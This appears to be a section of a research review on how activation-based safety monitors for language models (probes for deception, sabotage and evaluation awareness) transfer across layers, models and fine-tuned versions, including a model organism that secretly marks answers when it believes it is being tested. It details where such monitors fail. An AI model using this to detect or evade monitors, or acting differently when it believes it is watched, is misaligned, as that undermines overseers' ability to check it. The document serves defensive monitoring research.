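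Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six larger models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, at every layer. They built probes from 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", then tested whether the probes could separate real conversations from a benchmark on honesty. Every model's best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, but scores varied widely across layers. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the probes tended to rank the two classes in the wrong order.

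In Nemotron, the largest of the six models, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in the rest. A monitor that used a middle depth carried over from another model would lose about 0.3 in AUROC, so the third premise clearly fails here. When the researchers averaged the score over all the prompt's tokens, Nemotron's middle layers also separated the two sets. The failure therefore depends as much on the choice of token as on the layer.

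### Claude's band in a Qwen model

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, reused a whole range of depths in a new model. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have the trait they want to study. Theirs is a version of Qwen3.5-27B that puts the symbol § in its answer when it takes a prompt for a test, and rarely mentions testing in its reasoning. The symbol labels each prompt, and studies of hidden awareness usually lack such labels. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on the MMLU exam and 14.8% of answers in ordinary conversations. When told in its instructions that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model used the symbol in fewer than 1% of answers on every benchmark tested.

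The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations at earlier tokens. Their tools came from the original Qwen model, so nothing in them linked § with testing. They used one of these tools, the Jacobian lens, to measure how strongly the activations favoured words such as "benchmark" and "graded" over words such as "customer" and "production". They averaged the readings over layers 24 to 58 of 64, the equivalent of the 38–92% workspace band Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and didn't adjust the range to fit Qwen.

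The best of 22 such readouts had a median AUROC of 0.717 over four sets of prompts, measured at the tokens just before the model starts to reason. Its AUROC was 0.821 on ordinary conversations, 0.777 on reasoning puzzles, 0.657 on prompts with adjustable test cues, and 0.516, close to chance, on harmful requests edited to hint at a test. A readout based on Anthropic's shorter word list, "fictional" and "simulation", had a median of only 0.531. The 0.717 is probably somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best readout at the best of 11 positions.

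Prompt wording was again a strong baseline. The prompts in the puzzle set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, far better than the lens did.

Using Claude's band did no obvious harm. Donnelly and colleagues also tested ten linear probes, using labels from the original model to choose a layer for each probe and position. The best probe had a median of 0.661, lower than that of the lens, which used a fixed range of layers. But the probes and the lens differ in more than their layers, and they tried no other range for the lens, so the results don't show how much performance was lost by using Claude's band, if any. The range may well extend too far into the later layers. Wang and Reid placed the band of the closely related Qwen3.6-27B at layers 24 to 48. If the same band applies here, the average includes ten layers beyond it.

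The best layer for a probe can vary widely within one model. Across the probes and positions, the chosen layers ranged from 2 to 63. A probe built from the same 16 sentence pairs that Heidari and colleagues used did best at layer 14 just before the reply, layer 9 at the start of the reasoning and layer 36 a quarter of the way through it. At the first token of the user's message, it did best at layer 63, though that token can carry little information about the prompt. The best relative depth at any one of these positions would therefore be a poor predictor of the best depth at the others, even within the same model.

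### Reading several layers

Many monitor builders avoid relying on one layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues took activations from six layers, evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of depth, in each of several large models. Their simplest design trains a separate linear probe at each layer and averages the scores, leaving out any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or more. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69 on data with equal numbers of true and false labels, so this rule drops layers whose probes do little better than guessing. Their most complex design is a small transformer that compares activations across tokens and layers and can learn which layers to rely on.

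Their strongest probes detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of test environments, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agents' actions. These scores reflect the whole design, including about 153,000 training transcripts, so they don't show how much the extra layers contribute.

If the monitor reads six layers, the second premise can be weaker: a good layer must lie somewhere between 30% and 90% of depth, not at one known point. The six layers are 12 percentage points apart, so in an 80-layer model every layer in that range is within about five layers of one that the monitor reads. On the curves that Sadeghi and Becker measured, a gap of that size would barely reduce the probe's performance. Reading six layers also makes the third premise easier to check, because a builder with even a few labelled examples from the new model can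 compare the six probes and see whether the curve is flat.

The method would still fail on a model like Nemotron if the monitor read only the last token, because the signal at that token appeared only in the earliest layers. Reading more tokens would help more than reading more layers.

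## Can the trained detector itself be moved to a new model?

After choosing a layer in the new model, a builder still needs a detector to run there. The old monitor's recipe, weights and threshold might each carry over separately. The recipe is the training texts, the token position and the type of probe, and reusing it still means training a new probe. The weights are the values of w and b in the probe's formula that the old training produced. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and it comes with measured error rates, such as 5% false alarms.

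Retraining the detector on the new model with the same recipe is the safest choice, but it requires the labelled texts. A builder may have had to delete them, or may depend on a company that won't share them. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) recommends moving the detector's weights only in such cases, since retraining takes little compute and usually works better when the texts are available.

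### Why copied weights fail

A probe needs one weight for each dimension of the residual stream. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so neither model's probe fits the other. OLMo 3 7B also has 4,096, so a Llama probe would run on it but produce a meaningless score.

A model's coordinates are largely arbitrary. If we rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust all the weights that read from the stream or write to it, the model's output stays the same, apart from details of normalisation. Training therefore does little to favour any one set of coordinates, and two models trained from different random weights will end up with different ones. Rotation doesn't change CKA or nearest-neighbour scores, so two layers can look almost identical by these measures even when a probe copied from one to the other does no better than chance.

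### Translating a probe

The standard remedy is to run the same unlabelled texts through both models and fit a map from the new model's activations to the old model's:

h_old ≈ A h_new + c.

Here A is a matrix and c a constant vector. Putting this into the old probe's score gives

w·h_old + b ≈ w·(A h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b).

The moved probe therefore has weights Aᵀw, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, and constant w·c + b. The builder computes these once, so the monitor takes no more compute to run than an ordinary probe.

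Suppose two models have two-dimensional activations. The old model stores deception in its first coordinate and length in its second, so its deception probe is w = (1, 0). The new model stores deception plus length in its first coordinate and length in its second. We recover the old coordinates by subtracting the new second coordinate from the first and keeping the second unchanged. So A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the new model's deception probe is Aᵀw = (1, −1).

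| Text | Old activation | New activation | Score of copied probe (1, 0) | Score of moved probe (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and deceptive | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Long and honest | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The copied probe can't tell the two texts apart, while the moved one gives the same scores as the original.

Steering vectors follow a different rule from probes. Sadeghi and Becker explain that a steering vector is a change in the activations, so it has to go through a map from the old model to the new one. In the example, adding deception to the new model's activation means adding (1, 0), the direction that fails as a probe. The two rules give the same result only if the map is a pure rotation.

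The moved probe can also use only the information that the map A preserves. If the old model has 2,560 dimensions and the new one has 4,096, A can preserve at most 2,560 independent directions, and the moved probe cannot detect anything the larger model represents outside them.

### Which layers to pair

Fitting a map requires choosing a layer from each model, so relative depth matters here too. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fixed a layer in a smaller model and searched a larger one from the same family for the layer whose activations correlated best with that layer's. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, chose a layer in each model separately by training probes for unsafe tool use at every depth. The table counts the first layer as 1.

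| Models | Layers paired | Relative depth | How chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 of 6, 4 of 12 | 50%, 33% | highest correlation | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12, 10 of 24 | 50%, 42% | highest correlation | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26, 33 of 42 | 77%, 79% | highest correlation | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 9B and 27B | 19 of 32, 41 of 64 | 59%, 64% | best probe in each | Bonás and colleagues |
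| Ministral 3 8B and 14B | 22 of 34, 21 of 40 | 65%, 53% | best probe in each | Bonás and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 27 of 32, 79 of 80 | 84%, 99% | best probe in each | Bonás and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | all pairs | about 44% in each | set in advance | Sadeghi and Becker |
| Six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters | all pairs | 60% in each | set in advance | Alpman and Altun |

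Choosing the layer at equal relative depth would have been nearly right for the Gemma pair. For the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, it would have given a layer two above the one the search found. The probe-based choices differ by up to 15 percentage points of depth, but they are noisy. The validation set for Qwen3.5 9B, for example, contained only two unsafe responses.

None of this shows that equal relative depth is the best pairing. Sadeghi and Becker paired only equal depths, as did Alpman and Altun, who checked their 60% results at 50%. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also mapped between models at 50% of depth, because similarity between models was most consistent there. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compared relative depth with other ways of matching layers, and the best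 layer for a moved probe varied widely with the method. For probes moved from Llama 3.2 1B to the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was 18 with relative-depth matching, 5 with CKA, and anywhere from 2 to 21 with other methods. As with ordinary probes, accuracy may differ little between layers, which could explain much of this variation.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, combine all the layers instead of pairing individual ones. They describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts. Both models can use the same texts, so the similarities form a shared coordinate system. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, however, a map between single layers at 60% of depth scored 0.11 higher in AUROC with the same kind of probe.

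### Moved probes compared with retrained ones

Most early work moved steering vectors, which gives only indirect evidence about detectors. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), Bello, Das and colleagues mapped vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B at similar relative depths. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, the effects of moved vectors correlated highly with the effects of vectors made in the larger model. A concurrent study by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear map and, according to Bello and colleagues, had mixed or negative results with linear maps. Bonás and colleagues found that moved directions had no consistent advantage over directions estimated in the larger model.

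Chen and colleagues trained detectors (probes) on Pythia 70M, then applied them to Pythia 160M activations that they had mapped into the smaller model's activation space. Averaged over eight classification tasks, the probes' accuracy was close to that of probes trained on the larger model. The two models share a tokenizer and training data, which makes the mapping easier.

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between three families, using maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. To measure what survived, they used

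share kept = (AUROC of moved probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of new model's own probe − 0.5).

For truth and sentiment, the share was 81–91% in every direction between the models. Even a share this high can mean many more errors when the new model's own probe is nearly perfect. If that probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of its margin above chance (0.5) has an AUROC of 0.90, so the chance of ranking a random pair of examples wrongly rises from 3% to 10%.

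Alpman and Altun got better results with a simpler probe and a more constrained map. Their probe's weights are the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. They fitted the map on only 600 sentences and allowed it to rotate the activations but not stretch them. The table gives typical AUROC values over 12 model pairs, and the number of labelled examples from the new model that a freshly trained probe needed to match the moved one.

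| Test | Own probe | Moved probe | Labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 19 |
| Safe and unsafe requests with similar wording (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 4 or fewer |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 21 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 57 |

The last column shows that a builder who can label 60 examples gains little from moving a probe. The comparison also favors the moved probe on TruthfulQA, because a more carefully fitted probe reached 0.93 there in the new model. The moved probe kept only about three-quarters of that probe's advantage over guessing.

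These tests label the text, so the right answer is the same for every model, but many safety monitors look for something the model itself does. When Alpman and Altun tried to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.78 for the model's own probe to 0.71 for the moved one, and from 0.82 to 0.62 with a logistic probe. This was partly because different models changed their answers on different prompts. On prompts where the user favoured a different answer, agreement between models was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a perfectly moved probe would partly predict the old model's behaviour. A deception monitor could have the same problem if the new model deceives in different situations.

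### Why a closer fit can lose the signal

Alpman and Altun found that a map that reproduces activations more accurately doesn't always produce better moved probes. They compared their rotation with five more flexible maps, some of them neural networks. With 600 sentences, all five fitted the activations better but gave worse moved probes. With 20,000 sentences, the rotation explained 41% of the variation in held-out activations and the best-fitting alternatives explained 58–66%, but the rotation still gave the best probes.

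The explanation lies in what the fitting procedure rewards. Ridge regression, a common way to fit such maps, penalises large weights. In a simple case, it multiplies a direction with variance v by

v / (v + λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 100 keeps 99% of its size and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. Since a direction that hardly varies in the fitting texts contributes almost nothing to the error, the map can lose it and still score well.

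Safety-relevant directions are likely to be of this kind, because ordinary text contains few examples of what a monitor looks for. In Alpman and Altun's data, a quarter of the directions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in ordinary sentences. The other three-quarters held 20% of the squared weight of a TruthfulQA probe and 40% of the squared weight of a MATH-500 probe. Ridge regression shrank the least variable quarter seven times as much as the most variable one. A rotation can't shrink any direction within the space it covers, so it is a safer way to transfer a rare direction, although it describes ordinary text less well.

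Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variation in neutral text but only 13–47% in the texts about truth and sentiment. Chen and colleagues found that features tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently between GPT-2 models, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, with few in between. A good average similarity is therefore weak evidence that any particular concept will transfer well.

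Fitting the map on text that resembles the monitor's real input helps. When Alpman and Altun fitted the map on unlabelled questions in the style of TruthfulQA, the moved probe's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose by 0.047. But suitable text may be hard to find, as it may be when choosing a layer.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Moving a monitor to a fine-tuned version of the same model is easier. Fine-tuning keeps the number of layers and the width the same and starts from the old model's coordinates, so the builder can try the old probe at the old layer without a map.

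Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, one instruction-tuned and one distilled by DeepSeek (trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek's larger R1 model). On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17° to 35°. Retraining the probe on the successor would have raised AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.033.

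A turn of 35° can leave most of the separation between the two classes intact, because the probe measures only the component along its own weights. If the classes form round clouds of equal size and only the angle θ changes, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 82% at 35°. The probes on the distilled models kept 88–98%, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions the probe doesn't measure.

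A trained detector may not transfer in every model family. Tsatsos cites work by Connor Kissane and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of features. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as those trained on the chat version itself, but in Gemma v1 2B, the base model's autoencoders reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

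The depth of the monitor may matter too. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) fine-tuned 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa compared their activations before and after fine-tuning on the same 290 inputs, at 10, 25, 40, 60, 75, 90 and 100% of depth. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, the change grew towards the output. In GPT-2 and OPT, the last layer accounted for 98% or more of the change summed over the seven depths, compared with about half in the smallest Pythia model. In some of the small models, the pattern disappeared when Billa forced every layer to update by the same relative amount, so it partly reflects larger training steps near the output.

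This favours monitors in the middle of the network over those near the end, but it doesn't prove that a middle-layer probe is safe to reuse. Billa's main measure is

change = smallest value of ‖X − YR‖ over all rotations R,

where X and Y hold the activations before and after training, centred and scaled to the same overall size. It ignores any rotation, shift or rescaling that affects all inputs alike, and each of these can break an unchanged probe or its threshold. Tsatsos, who compared directions without removing rotation, found that the safety direction had turned at every layer. Billa also didn't test instruction tuning or training from human feedback, the kinds of fine-tuning that a deployed model usually receives.

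### Why the threshold needs its own check

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so we can't use it to check whether an old threshold still works. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then gives 5% false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts are all 0.5 higher in the new model, the AUROC stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 13%.

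Tsatsos's results show this kind of failure. On a second test set, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38–68%, although AUROC on that test set changed by no more than 0.042.

New input can hurt a detector as much as a new model can. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset, then applied it to the safe requests in XSTest. False alarms rose to 31% for moved probes and 27% for the new model's own probes. When they reset the threshold to give 5% false alarms on XSTest's safe requests, the moved probes caught 81% of unsafe requests and the model's own probes caught 86%. Moved logistic probes caught only 51%, even though their AUROC of 0.91 was not far below the simpler moved probes' 0.97.

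Resetting the threshold requires only harmless examples, which are usually plentiful, but targeting a low false-alarm rate requires many of them. With 125 harmless prompts, an estimated false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points. A target of 0.1% would require thousands of prompts, because even 1,000 would produce only one false alarm on average. Harmless examples alone also can't show how many harmful cases the monitor still catches.

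### What refitting costs

For a linear probe, the main cost of refitting is the labels, because the computation is light.

A Jacobian lens, by contrast, needs no labels but far more computation. For each prompt, the standard method runs one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, and each pass covers all the layers. Qwen3.6-27B has 5,120 dimensions, so 25 prompts take 128,000 backward passes. If each prompt has 128 tokens and a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward one, the total is roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 40 minutes for this, and about a day for the 1,000 prompts that Anthropic used. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on the Hugging Face site, contains lenses for eight models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters, each fitted on 25 prompts, so some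 builders can skip this step.

A refitted lens also provides a way to move a monitor without mapping one model onto another. Leaving aside normalisation, the lens's score for a word at layer ℓ is

u·(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)) = (J(ℓ)ᵀu)·h(ℓ),

where u is the word's vector in the unembedding. This is a linear probe whose weights come from the same transpose rule, except that the map leads to the model's own output instead of to another model. The vocabulary does the work of shared coordinates, so a list of words such as "benchmark" and "graded" can go from one model to the next as long as each word is a single token in both. The builder still has to choose words that suit the new model and set a new threshold for their scores.
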